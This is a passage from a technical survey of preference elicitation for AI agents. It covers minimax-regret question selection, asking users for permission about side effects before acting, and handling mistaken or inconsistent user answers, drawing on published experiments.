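Plain maximin has a matching property, since removing hypotheses can't make the worst case worse. The pessimistic score in the earlier sections could drop after an answer only because updating raised a doubtful hypothesis back to full possibility.

The proof covers only the guarantee, so a question can still increase a user's actual loss. Suppose a user with w = 0.6 values ham at 7, cheese at 6.6, fish at 6.4 and duck at 6. Before asking, the agent would have given her ham, her favourite. She truthfully says that she prefers ham to duck, and if the agent stops asking there, it gives her cheese. Her answer has improved the agent's guarantee from 3 to 0.8 but left her 0.4 worse off.

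### Questions that guarantee nothing

The current solution strategy compares the present recommendation with its strongest rival. It doesn't always pick the best single question. Three of the six possible comparisons guarantee a larger fall in regret than the strategy's question, "Ham or duck?" For example, "Cheese or duck?" splits the weights at about 0.64 and leaves a regret of at most 0.57 after either answer, so regret is guaranteed to fall by at least 2.43. The strategy is popular because the agent already knows the recommendation and its rival from calculating minimax regret, so it doesn't have to evaluate every possible question.

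Another advantage of the current solution strategy is that it doesn't require a question to guarantee a reduction in regret. In the folder example, the minimax regret is 0.8. If the assistant asks "May I delete the drafts?" and the user says no, K and N remain and the regret is still 0.8. An agent that asks only questions with a positive guarantee would therefore not ask this one. The pessimistic score was short-sighted in the same way. The current solution strategy compares leaving the folder alone with one of its two equally strong rivals, say deletion. If the user would rather have the folder left alone, it then compares that with archiving, and her second answer shows which action to take. The assistant thus follows the two-question plan without having to look two questions ahead.

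Wang and Boutilier found the problem to be severe when they simulated an agent that bids in three auctions at once and chooses among 27 combinations of bids. In each of 40 runs, they drew a user's utilities at random and let the agent ask standard-gamble questions. When the agent chose questions by their guaranteed improvement, it ran out of worthwhile ones after at most five in every run. At that point, minimax regret still averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual loss averaged 0.3.

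Their remedy was to weight the two answers by how likely each would be if all remaining utilities were equally probable, and to ask the question with the largest expected improvement. Average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual loss fell below 0.1 after five. This brings back probabilities, but only for choosing questions. The agent still chooses its action by minimax regret, so a poor guess about the probabilities means the user has to answer more questions, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

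Boutilier and colleagues argue that under the current solution strategy, the user could give either answer as long as regret is above 0. The rival must be better than the recommendation under some hypothesis, or there would be no regret. The recommendation must be better under another, or the rival would have been at least as good a recommendation. This argument can fail when options tie for the lowest maximum regret. Suppose three options are worth (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) under two hypotheses. Each has a maximum regret of 1, so the agent may recommend the first option and ask the user to compare it with the second. She could choose the second option under either hypothesis, because the two options are worth the same under the second hypothesis. Her answer would then rule out neither hypothesis, and the agent could repeat the question forever. This is another case of the drowning effect,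 this time with regrets. A designer can prevent it by discarding any option that another option at least matches under every hypothesis and beats under at least one.

### Choosing questions by worst-case utility

An agent with numerical utilities could also keep maximin and ask whichever questions raise the worst-case utility most. The system in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) asks a fixed number of questions of the form "Do you prefer this item or that one?" and then recommends an item. It chooses the questions to either maximize worst-case utility or minimize worst-case regret, assuming the answers will be as unhelpful as possible. The intended users include officials who allocate scarce housing in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people are homeless on any given night and 22,769 units became available in a year. These officials can choose between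 two policies more easily than they can state exact weights for fairness and efficiency.

One of their theorems shows how poorly worst-case utility can measure a question's value. If the set of possible recommendations and the set of possible weights are both convex, no list of questions, however long, raises the guaranteed utility. The set of weights is convex in their model, and the set of recommendations is convex if any blend of two recommendations is also available.

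The sandwich example shows why. Ham is worth 7 to everyone, so the agent can guarantee 7 without asking. For a user with w = 0.6, no sandwich, or pair of halves from two sandwiches, is worth more than 7. Whatever the agent asks, it might get the answer this user would give, and then it still can't guarantee more than 7. Measured by worst-case utility, every question is therefore worthless. Yet a single question reduces the maximum regret from 3 to 0.8 or less, and a user who cares only about flavour gets a sandwich worth 10 instead of 7. Her gain doesn't raise the worst-case utility, which is still limited by the user with w = 0.6.

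When the agent must choose from a list of separate options, questions can raise the worst-case utility, as the open question about the folder did. Vayanos and colleagues therefore concentrate on such lists, although they prove that just computing the guaranteed utility of a given set of questions is then NP-hard, even with only two possible recommendations. They also report that the best questions under worst-case utility differ from the best under regret, so a designer must choose the decision rule before the questions.

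*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) applies the worst-case utility version in a study with online workers about which COVID-19 patients should have priority. The algorithm picks one question at a time and narrows the set of possible utilities after each answer. This gives recommendations with higher worst-case utility than fixing the whole list of questions in advance, because each new question can depend on the earlier answers.

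### Cars and houses

Boutilier and colleagues tested the current solution strategy on much larger problems. In one, the agent had to recommend a rental car described by 26 attributes, with about 62 billion possible configurations, and in another, a house from about 48 million possibilities. The agent asked bound questions, which ask whether some part of the user's utility lies above a given number. To choose a bound question under this strategy, the agent considers only the quantities that affect the recommendation or its strongest alternative, picks the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds, and asks about the midpoint.

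The results are averages over 45 simulated users. For the cars, minimax regret started at about 18 per cent of the value of the best choice. It fell below 2 per cent after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. For the houses, it fell from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions.

A simpler strategy always asked about the widest gap in the user's utility function. It has a better theoretical guarantee, since it must eventually bring regret below any chosen level. But it did much worse on the cars because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had. On problems small enough to compare the two, the current solution strategy was nearly as good as a far slower method that calculates how much each possible question would reduce regret on average.

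Computing exact minimax regret for the car problem took 83 seconds per question on average, which is slow enough to matter in a conversation. A five-second limit made the recommendations approximate but left the questions almost as effective.

All the simulated users answered accurately. Eighty questions is far more than most people would tolerate for a rental car, though Boutilier and colleagues suggest it would be reasonable for high-stakes purchases. They also proposed a version that compares two complete options, as in the sandwich example, but did not test it in these experiments.

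### Eliciting rewards for a sequence of decisions

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extended the method to agents that act many times. In a Markov decision process, the agent moves between states, and each action in each state earns a reward. The agent knows how its actions change the state, but only has upper and lower bounds on the rewards because the rewards depend on what the user wants. It has to find a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

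Regret is harder to calculate here than worst-case value. An agent can work out a maximin policy one step at a time, but doing the same with regret would let the adversary choose new rewards at every step, as if the user's preferences kept changing. Regan and Boutilier therefore make the adversary choose one set of rewards for the whole process. This makes exact calculation feasible only for small problems, although a faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent.

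Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least b, and each answer halves the range for that reward. They tested two ways of choosing a policy, maximin and minimax regret, with each of two ways of choosing questions. One is to ask about the reward with the widest range. The other, the current solution strategy, multiplies each range by how often the current policy or its rival would collect that reward. They ran all four combinations on 20 randomly generated processes, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Besides the guarantees, they measured true regret, which is the loss compared with the best policy for the simulated user's actual rewards.

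The minimax-regret policies had lower true regret than the maximin policies by what Regan and Boutilier call a wide margin. With the current solution strategy, the agent found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, or less than one per unknown reward. It needed just under 100 on average to prove that its policy was optimal. Combining minimax regret with the current solution strategy even achieved a better worst-case value than the procedures designed to maximize it, except at the beginning. The questions concerned the rewards that mattered, so the agent soon had better information for choosing a cautious policy.

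The current solution strategy also left most of the user's preferences unknown. It asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. At the end, the ranges of the rewards still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Asking about the widest range reduced the total to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly.

A second test used a computing centre that divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. It had 90 states and ten actions, which makes 900 state-action pairs.

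| Measure | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations asked about, with the current solution strategy | 12% | 68% |
| True regret after 200 questions | Almost zero | Higher |

These results strongly support using regret to choose questions, but they come from simulations in which every answer was correct. The advantage in true regret also depends on how the simulated users were made. In the random processes, Regan and Boutilier drew the true rewards uniformly from a fixed interval, so the extreme cases that maximin guards against were rare. Maximin's caution might be more useful for an agent whose users often had such extreme preferences.

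### Options that nobody takes

The main objection to minimax regret is that it violates the principle of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that adding an option should not change the agent's preference between the options it already had. The assistant without permission to delete files archived the drafts, with a maximum regret of 0.2. If the user then grants that permission, the best available action when D is true is worth 1 instead of 0.2, so the maximum regret of archiving rises to 1. Deleting also has a maximum regret of 1, and leaving the folder alone still has 0.8. The assistant therefore leaves the folder alone, so gaining a permission it doesn't use has stopped it from archiving. Maximin would have left the folder alone in both cases.

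Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge the violation and note that Leonard Savage, who introduced the rule, could not defend it categorically. They reply that they use regret to measure how much worse off a person could be because a system doesn't know what she wants, whereas critics usually discuss it as a theory of how people should choose or how they feel about their choices.

This explains why the number depends on the available options, since a user who could have had her drafts deleted really does lose more when the assistant archives them, but it doesn't make the switch from archiving to inaction any more sensible. Boutilier and colleagues have a better answer to the related charge that the rule is too cautious. They reply that a few well-chosen questions usually make regret very small, and the same reply works here. With permission to delete, the assistant can ask whether the user would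 rather have the drafts deleted or left alone. Her answer separates D from K, and the assistant then deletes or archives with no regret. Once regret is zero, a new option can displace the chosen action only if it is at least as good under every remaining hypothesis or better under one of them. The objection still fully applies when the user can't be reached and the agent has to choose while its regret is large.

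## Asking permission for the effects that block a safe plan

So far the agent has chosen from a short list of actions. A robot that has to cross a building chooses from a huge number of plans, and each plan may change several things, such as the position of a box or the state of a carpet. Suppose the robot changes only what it knows it is allowed to change, and every route to its goal changes something else. Every plan is then unacceptable under some plausible hypothesis about human preferences, so the robot stays where it is. It could ask about every object in the building, but most of the answers would not affect its plan.

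### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes lead through an open door, d1, and a closed one, d2. On these routes, moving box b1 is fastest, moving box b2 takes a little longer, and walking around the boxes is slowest. There is also a third box, b3, and a third door, d3. The user knows which boxes hold fragile things, but the robot doesn't.

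The paper describes the building as a list of features, such as the position of each box, and sorts them into three classes. The robot knows that it may change the free features, which include its own position and the switch, and that it must not change the locked ones. It has no information about whether the user minds changes to the unknown ones, which here are the carpet, the boxes and the doors. These seven features give 128 hypotheses about the user's preferences, one for each combination of features the user might mind the robot changing.

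Until the user gives permission, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked, however unlikely she is to object. It finds its best plan with a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. The program maximizes the reward while keeping these variables at zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

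### Discarding irrelevant features

A feature is worth asking about only if some combination of answers would lead the robot to change it. The robot finds these features by locking more and more of them and planning again each time:

1. With no unknown feature locked, the best route crosses the carpet.
2. With the carpet locked, the best route moves b1 and opens d2.
3. With the carpet and b1 locked, it moves b2 and opens d2.
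4. With the carpet and d2 locked, none of these routes is left.
5. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the best route walks around the boxes and opens d2.

No plan on the list changes b3, d1 or d3, so the robot never asks about them. The other four features have 16 subsets that the user might lock, but the robot has to plan for only five of them. If the best plan under one set of locks doesn't change some other feature, it is still the best plan when that feature is locked too. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute still doubles with each relevant feature.

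### The question with the least maximum regret

In the 2018 paper, the robot already has a safe plan, perhaps a long detour, and may interrupt the user once to ask about k features. The user answers for each feature separately. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the robot asks, "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?", and the user replies that it may move Box 1 but not Box 2.

The robot chooses the question by minimax regret, but the regret compares questions rather than actions. It is the most the robot could lose by asking about these k features instead of the best other k features. For a question q,

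MR(q) = max over plans p of [V(p) − V(best plan allowed if the user permits only q ∩ F(p))]

where F(p) is the set of unknown features that plan p changes and V is the value of a plan. The maximum covers only plans from the list above that change at most k unknown features, because no single question could open the others.

Suppose the carpet route takes 4 steps, the route past b1 takes 6, the route past b2 takes 7, the route around the boxes takes 9, and the safe detour takes 20. The robot may ask about two features.

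| Question | Worst case | Steps after this question | Steps after the best other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and d2 | She would permit only b1 and d2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Carpet and one box | She would permit only b1 and d2 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Any pair without the carpet | She would permit only the carpet | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The robot asks about the carpet and d2. Permission to move a box would save a few steps only if the robot may also open the door.

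The robot doesn't have to evaluate all six pairs. Once it finds that the carpet route is the worst case for "b1 and d2", it can skip every other pair that leaves out the carpet, since none of them does better in that case. It can also start with a few features and add others only when a worst-case plan changes them. If it starts with the carpet and d2, the worst-case plan changes b1, so the robot adds b1. The worst-case plans for all pairs of these three features change no other features, so the robot can stop without considering b2.

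Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 layouts of a six-by-six grid, each with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty of up to 1 for each bare square, so it preferred the carpets. Two edges of the grid had no carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. The method always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and its running time grew much more slowly than that of exhaustive search as the questions covered more features.

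The best existing heuristic, Chain of Adversaries, builds its question greedily around the most valuable plan. Zhang and colleagues show a case in which its question has a maximum regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best question. These figures would result if the best route crossed carpets 1 and 2 with no penalty, walking around carpet 2 added a penalty of 1, a separate route over carpet 3 had a penalty of 10, and avoiding all the carpets had a penalty of 20. The heuristic asks about carpets 1 and 2. If the user would permit only carpet 3, the robot avoids all the carpets and incurs a penalty of 20 instead of 10. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 limits the maximum regret to 1, the penalty for walking around carpet 2.

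In the grid tests, the heuristic did well when the robot could ask about only a few features, and even random questions did well when they covered nearly all the carpets. The gap was widest between these extremes, such as when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The tests measured the quality of a single question to a simulated user, so they don't show how well people would answer a question about four carpets at once.

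### When no safe plan exists yet

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, remove the detour. Staying put would avoid all side effects, but it doesn't count as a safe plan because the robot has to reach the switch. The robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to ask as few questions as possible. Once it has a safe plan, it can use the 2018 method to look for a better one.

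This version has three routes. Each has a permission set, which contains the unknown features that the user would have to free: {carpet}, {b1, d2} and {b2, d2}. The robot also works out the refusal sets, the smallest sets of refusals that would close every route. These are {carpet, d2} and {carpet, b1, b2}. The paper calls them irreducible infeasible sets, after a similar idea in linear programming.

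The robot can conclude that no safe plan exists once the user has refused at least one feature in every permission set. If she has instead granted at least one feature in every refusal set, it can conclude that a safe plan does exist. This is because, if every plan still lacked some permission, the features she had not granted would include an entire refusal set, which contradicts the condition.

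Anyone who implements this should compute the refusal sets from their definition, because the paper's formula is too narrow. It requires a refusal set to share exactly one feature with each permission set. Suppose one plan crosses carpets 1 and 2, another crosses carpets 2 and 3, and a third crosses carpets 1 and 3. If the human refuses permission for any two carpets, all three plans are ruled out, but those two carpets are also one plan's permission set, so they share two features with it. No refusal set satisfies the formula, and the robot would conclude, before asking anything, that it had a safe plan.

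### Choosing the next question

Each answer brings the robot closer to one of the two outcomes. A "yes" settles every refusal set that contains the feature, and a "no" closes every permission set that contains it. If p(f) is the probability that the user would permit a change to feature f, the simpler of the paper's two rules picks the feature with the highest value of

p(f) × (share of remaining refusal sets containing f) + (1 − p(f)) × (share of remaining permission sets containing f)

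If every probability is 0.5, the carpet scores 0.67, d2 scores 0.58 and each box scores 0.42. The robot asks about the carpet first. If she says no, it asks about d2, and it asks about the boxes only if she permits d2. It needs 1.9 questions on average and never more than four.

Pursuing the plan most likely to be safe can take more questions than following the rule. In an example from the paper, one plan changes features 1 and 2 and another changes features 1 and 3. The probability that a change is permitted is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. An agent pursuing the plan most likely to be safe asks about feature 2 or 3 first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Under the rule, the agent asks about feature 1 first, because a refusal there rules out both plans, and needs 1.7 on average.

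The rule can also go wrong. If feature 1 has a probability of 0.9 and the others have 0.1, the rule still starts with feature 1 and takes 2.71 questions on average. But the chance that a safe plan exists is only about 17 per cent, so asking about features 2 and 3 first, to try to prove that none exists, takes only 2.09 questions on average. The paper's second rule finds this order because it estimates how many more questions each outcome would require and weights that number by the outcome's probability.

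Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on six-by-six grids with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each setting. Both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions, the second slightly closer. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy exactly took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule took. Simpler rules that aimed only for a safe plan or only for a proof of impossibility did well when permission was very likely or very unlikely. On a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, the robot had five seconds to list as many permission and refusal sets as it could. The second rule again needed the fewest questions.

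### A proof that no safe plan exists

If the user refuses the carpet and d2, the robot stops and tells her that it can't reach the switch safely. She then knows that no further answer will help unless she takes back a refusal. A paralyzed agent would also stand still, but it couldn't tell her whether another answer might help. Permitting the carpet would be enough to open a route, while permitting d2 would open one only if she also let the robot move a box.

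The conclusion must be true because the robot's list contains a best plan for every combination of permissions that allows one. If a refusal blocks every plan on the list, no unlisted plan can be safe either. When the list may be incomplete, as on the large grid, the robot checks the conclusion by running the linear program as if the user had granted everything she hasn't yet refused. If that produces no plan, no safe plan exists.

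Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that such an agent stops working when side effects are unavoidable, even if its user would prefer the job done with minimal damage. She might accept some dirt on a rug if avoiding it made the job take ten times as long. This is a fair criticism of treating every refusal as absolute. The agent could reduce the problem by telling her which refusals blocked its plans, so that she could reconsider them.

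### What remains without probabilities

The 2018 method needs numerical values for the plans but no probabilities for the user's answers. The 2020 method uses such probabilities only to choose the order of the questions. It doesn't use them to find or update the permission and refusal sets, or to decide when to stop. Bad probabilities can therefore make the user answer extra questions, but they can't lead the robot to change something without permission or to give up too early.

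There is also a limit on the number of questions that doesn't depend on probabilities. Allen, Hellerstein and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of DNF Formulas*, study the general problem of testing variables one by one until the results prove a logical formula true or false. Finding the order with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, even for simple formulas like the robot's. In the worst case, however, the number of tests needed is at most quadratic in the size of the proofs. For the robot, this follows from a simple procedure:

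1. The robot picks any plan that no refusal has closed and asks about all its remaining unknown features. If the user permits them all, it has a safe plan.
2. Otherwise it picks another open plan and does the same.
3. Consider any refusal set in which she has granted nothing so far. It shares a feature with the new plan. She hasn't granted that feature, and she hasn't refused it either, or the plan would be closed. The robot is therefore about to ask about it for the first time.
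4. Each round thus uses up at least one feature of every such refusal set, so there can't be more rounds than there are features in the largest one.

If no plan changes more than three unknown features and no refusal set contains more than four features, twelve questions are always enough, no matter how many objects are in the building. The robot may consider the open plans in any order. An agent that can only rank refusals by plausibility could start with the plan whose refusals seem least plausible.

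Some questions take more effort to answer than others, for example if the user has to open a box to see what is in it. Charikar, Fagin and colleagues, in *Query Strategies for Priced Information*, compare the total effort of the questions asked with the least effort that would have settled the matter. For formulas like the robot's, Cicalese (2010), in *Competitive Boolean Function Evaluation*, reports that no fixed strategy can guarantee a ratio below the size of the largest minimal proof for every assignment of effort to the questions. He also reports that a known method achieves this ratio. In the building, the largest minimal proof is the refusal of the carpet and both boxes, so the ratio is three.

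### One open question or several narrow ones

The robot could instead ask, "How would you like me to get to the switch?" If the user replies, "Go over the carpet, it needs cleaning anyway," one answer is enough. If she replies, "Whatever is quickest, but don't break anything," the robot has learned more about her goal but still has no clear permission to dirty the carpet or move a box. The open question about the folder scored well earlier because the assistant assumed the user would name one of its three actions. Narrow questions may take more answers, but each answer moves a feature out of the unknown class.

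They may also be easier to answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had 388 people convey their preferences about news articles, the ethics of stealing bread, or the format of valid email addresses. Some answered questions from GPT-4 for five minutes, and others wrote a description. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments on new cases. Its predictions were better after yes-or-no questions than after written descriptions in all three areas, although the difference for moral judgments may have been due to chance. People also found yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing. Open questions can draw out broader information, but Li and colleagues warn that such questions may be too broad or too hard to answer.

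People also describe their wishes incompletely. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". A robot would be too strict if it treated such a statement as a complete list of permissions, and too lax if it treated a vague statement as general approval. Narrow questions can also make people overestimate how fully they have expressed their preferences. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), users who compared pairs of options felt that the questions covered their preferences well, but felt this much less after they saw the test cases. Both experiments dealt with tastes and judgments rather than permission to act, so they are only indirect evidence about the robot.

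### What a "yes" permits

In the basic method, a "yes" to "May I open d2?" lets the robot open the door in any plan and leave it open, though the user may have assumed that the robot would close it again. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider permission to change a feature as long as the robot restores it by the end. This adds possible questions, but not all of them are worth asking. Closing d2 takes only one extra step, so their method gave priority to asking about the carpet over asking whether the door could stay open.

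Separate permissions may also be unsafe in combination. The user might not mind an open inner door or an open outer door, but if both are open the cat can escape. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves that when two effects are each allowed but one must not follow the other, a control that checks only the current effect against a fixed list of permitted effects must either allow the forbidden sequence or block an effect that is harmless on its own. The robot's method has the same gap, because it assumes that whether the user minds one change doesn't depend on the others. To close the gap, the robot would have to ask about the combination or remember what it had already changed.

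A permission may also outlast the situation in which the user gave it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites simulations in which a rule based on one decision did not fit a later case. As a compromise, *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for software agents, lets users allow an action once or for the whole session. The longer approval saves them from further prompts without widening what the agent may access. Users may also want to take a permission back, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, found few research systems that let them.

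A user who permits a change doesn't necessarily want it. Based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that trimming the permissions of a chosen plan differs from choosing a less intrusive plan. The robot in the 2020 paper considers many plans, but it minimizes the number of questions it asks, not the number of things it changes. So it might get permission to move a box even though another route would have disturbed nothing the user cared about.

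### Features that nobody listed

The robot asks only about features in its model. If the designer listed the boxes and doors but left out the carpet, the route across the carpet would appear to change only the robot's position. The robot would regard the plan as safe and take that route without asking. Treating unknown features as locked doesn't help, because the carpet isn't in any of the three classes.

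Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this normal outside the laboratory, where designers can't foresee every side effect. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible, and its model leaves out the effect on a rug in its path. They propose that the robot learn from the user's feedback which actions to avoid, or that a person rearrange the surroundings, for example by moving the rug. But someone has to notice the problem first, possibly only after the robot has dirtied the rug, so the researchers limit their proposals to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

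## Answers that are mistaken or inconsistent

People misread questions, get distracted or change their minds. If an agent treats each answer as certain, one mistake can permanently rule out the user's true preferences without any sign that something went wrong. An agent that attaches a degree of confidence to each answer can recover from mistakes and notice when answers conflict, but it has to ask more questions.

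### One wrong answer

In the sandwich example, the agent chooses between cheese, duck, fish and ham by their grades for flavour and price. Adam and Destercke consider a user whose weight on flavour, w, is 0.9. She values duck at 9 and fish at 7.6, but through inattention says she prefers fish. Fish is at least as good as duck only if w is at most 2/3, so an agent that accepts her answer rules out every higher weight, including 0.9. Later answers can only narrow the range further, so the agent can never recover her true weight.

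The regret figures do not reflect the mistake. With w between 0 and 2/3, cheese has the lowest maximum regret, 0.67, although this user would lose 3.6 by getting cheese instead of duck. Under the current solution strategy, the agent next asks, "Cheese or ham?" She correctly says ham, which leaves w between 0.5 and 2/3. Ham is the best sandwich throughout that range, so the agent stops with a maximum regret of 0 and gives her ham, which is worth 2 less to her than duck.

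Her answers could not have contradicted each other under this strategy, because either answer to each question fits some remaining hypothesis. *Uncertainty in preference modelling* (Destercke, 2026) lists this as a drawback of treating answers as certain, since the method by construction cannot detect errors.

### Confidence in an answer

Adam and Destercke's method gives each answer a confidence α between 0 and 1. The possibility of a hypothesis h, judged by that answer alone, is

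π(h) = 1 if h agrees with the answer, and 1 − α if h contradicts it

The confidence α is therefore the necessity of the user's answer. The agent rules out every hypothesis that contradicts the answer when α = 1, as before, and learns nothing when α = 0. If the user picks fish over duck with α = 0.7, weights up to 2/3 have possibility 1, while higher weights, including her true one, keep possibility 0.3.

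The user can state her confidence, perhaps in words that the agent converts to a number, or the designer can set one value for all answers, which requires no effort from the user. Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025), in *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l’inférence*, define her confidence α as the highest price she would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if her statement is true and nothing otherwise. Few people would think about a sandwich this way, so a fixed value seems more practical for an everyday assistant.

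The same idea applies to the shared folder. If the user says she wants the drafts deleted, and the assistant has 0.6 confidence in her answer, the other two hypotheses drop to 0.4. Deletion then has a pessimistic utility of 0.6, equal to the confidence in her answer, so the assistant deletes the drafts if the default scores less than 0.6.

### Combining answers and noticing a conflict

To combine several answers, the agent takes the minimum or the product of the possibilities they give each hypothesis. In Adam and Destercke's continuation of the example, the user compares ham with duck and answers with a confidence of 0.9. The paper prints her answer as "ham over duck", but she must have chosen duck, because the weights the paper keeps, 0.7 and above, are those for which duck is better.

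| Weight on flavour | "Fish over duck", α = 0.7 | "Duck over ham", α = 0.9 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Between 2/3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 or more | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Her true weight of 0.9 is now among the most plausible. The table also shows that her answers conflict, because no weight has possibility 1. A hypothesis that agreed with every answer would get 1 from each, so both the minimum and the product would be 1. Adam and Destercke measure the conflict as 1 minus the highest possibility, which here is 0.7. The absence of a conflict doesn't prove that the answers are right, though, since the highest possibility was still 1 after "fish over duck" alone.

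This test works only if the agent doesn't rescale the possibilities. The update rule for truthful answers raised the possibility of the most plausible remaining hypothesis to 1 after each answer, which would erase the evidence of a conflict. Probabilistic methods must also rescale, and they lose the same evidence. As Destercke points out, multiplying two probability distributions gives a total below 1 even when they agree, so a total below 1 doesn't indicate a conflict.

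The choice between minimum and product matters when answers support each other. If the user says twice that she wants the drafts deleted, each time with α = 0.6, the minimum leaves the other hypotheses at 0.4, while the product lowers them to 0.16. The product treats the answers as independent, which is reasonable if she makes only occasional slips. The minimum is safer if she has misunderstood the question and would make the same mistake again. It also needs only a ranking. In simulations with users who made no mistakes, Adam and Destercke found that regret fell faster with the product, and they suggest that the minimum may be overcautious. But they warn that when hypotheses lose plausibility faster, the agent is less likely to ask about them again and discover a mistake.

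### Averaging regret over levels of plausibility

Maximum regret is defined for a set of hypotheses, whereas the agent now has a ranking. Adam and Destercke therefore compute it for several sets and take an average. If λ₁ = 1 > λ₂ > … > λₙ are the levels of possibility in use, and λₙ₊₁ = 0, the averaged regret of an action a is

sum over i of (λᵢ − λᵢ₊₁) · MR(a, hypotheses with possibility at least λᵢ)

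After "fish over duck" with α = 0.7, the levels are 1 and 0.3. The average is 0.7 times the regret for weights up to 2/3 plus 0.3 times the regret for the full range.

| Sandwich | Maximum regret, w up to 2/3 | Maximum regret, any w | Averaged regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.67 | 5 | 1.97 |
| Duck | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fish | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ham | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |

The agent still recommends cheese, but with a regret of 1.97 instead of 0.67. Its next question also changes. Duck is now the strongest rival to cheese because the agent again counts duck's large advantage at high weights. The agent asks "Cheese or duck?" and the user says duck. It then recommends ham, whose strongest rival is also duck, and asks "Ham or duck?" She says duck again, which contradicts her mistaken answer about fish. The agent that treated her answers as certain had already stopped and given her ham.

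If all three answers have α = 0.7 and the agent combines them by the minimum, every weight has possibility 0.3. The agent knows no more about the user's preferences than it did at the start, when ham had a maximum regret of 3. But the averaged regret of ham is 0.9, because Adam and Destercke assign zero regret to the levels that no hypothesis reaches. Averaged regret limits the user's actual loss only when her answers are right, and a conflict makes it misleadingly low. The agent therefore has to check the conflict as well as the regret.

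### Simulated users who make mistakes

Adam and Destercke tested the method in 200 simulations, each with 30 random alternatives graded on four criteria. The simulated users answered correctly 70 per cent of the time and at random otherwise. Since a random choice between two options is right half the time, about 15 per cent of the answers were wrong. Each run ended when the agent found a conflict, had asked 15 questions or had reduced its regret to zero. The table shows the users' true regret on a scale from 0 to 1.

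| Confidence α | Mean true regret | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 1 (answers taken as certain) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

When the agent treated users' answers as certain, they lost more than twice as much as when it used α = 0.7. An α of 0.5 worked as well as 0.7, so the agent doesn't need to know the exact error rate. In later simulations, Destercke likewise found that too much confidence did limited damage and too little slowed the agent only slightly.

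Part of the advantage may come from stopping early. An agent that allowed for mistakes stopped at the first conflict, sometimes after only three questions, while an agent with α = 1 never detected a conflict and went on collecting wrong answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of stopping early from the effect of allowing for mistakes.

All the users were simulated and erred at the same rate on every question. Real people probably make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, where a mistake does them little harm, but they can also misunderstand a whole series of questions in the same way. Destercke was still using synthetic data in 2026 and says studying real users is "another job altogether".

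### The cost of doubting answers

Adam and Destercke prove that, for the same questions and answers, averaged regret is at least as high as the regret the agent would compute if it treated the answers as certain. This is because a doubtful answer leaves in place hypotheses that a certain one would rule out. So an agent that stops asking once regret falls below a fixed level usually has to ask more questions if it trusts the answers less.

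Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, give an idea of how many more questions are needed, using a different method that tolerates errors. For each hypothesis about the user's preferences, their agent counts how many of the user's answers would be mistakes. It stops asking when all the hypotheses within two mistakes of the lowest count agree on the best option. They compared this method with minimax regret under the current solution strategy, using 1,000 options and simulated users who gave wrong answers 10 per cent of the time.

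| Number of criteria | Questions, answers taken as certain | Best option found | Questions, errors tolerated | Best option found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 60% | 10.7 | 100% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 34% | 22.2 | 100% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 34% | 30.4 | 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 28% | 35.9 | 100% |

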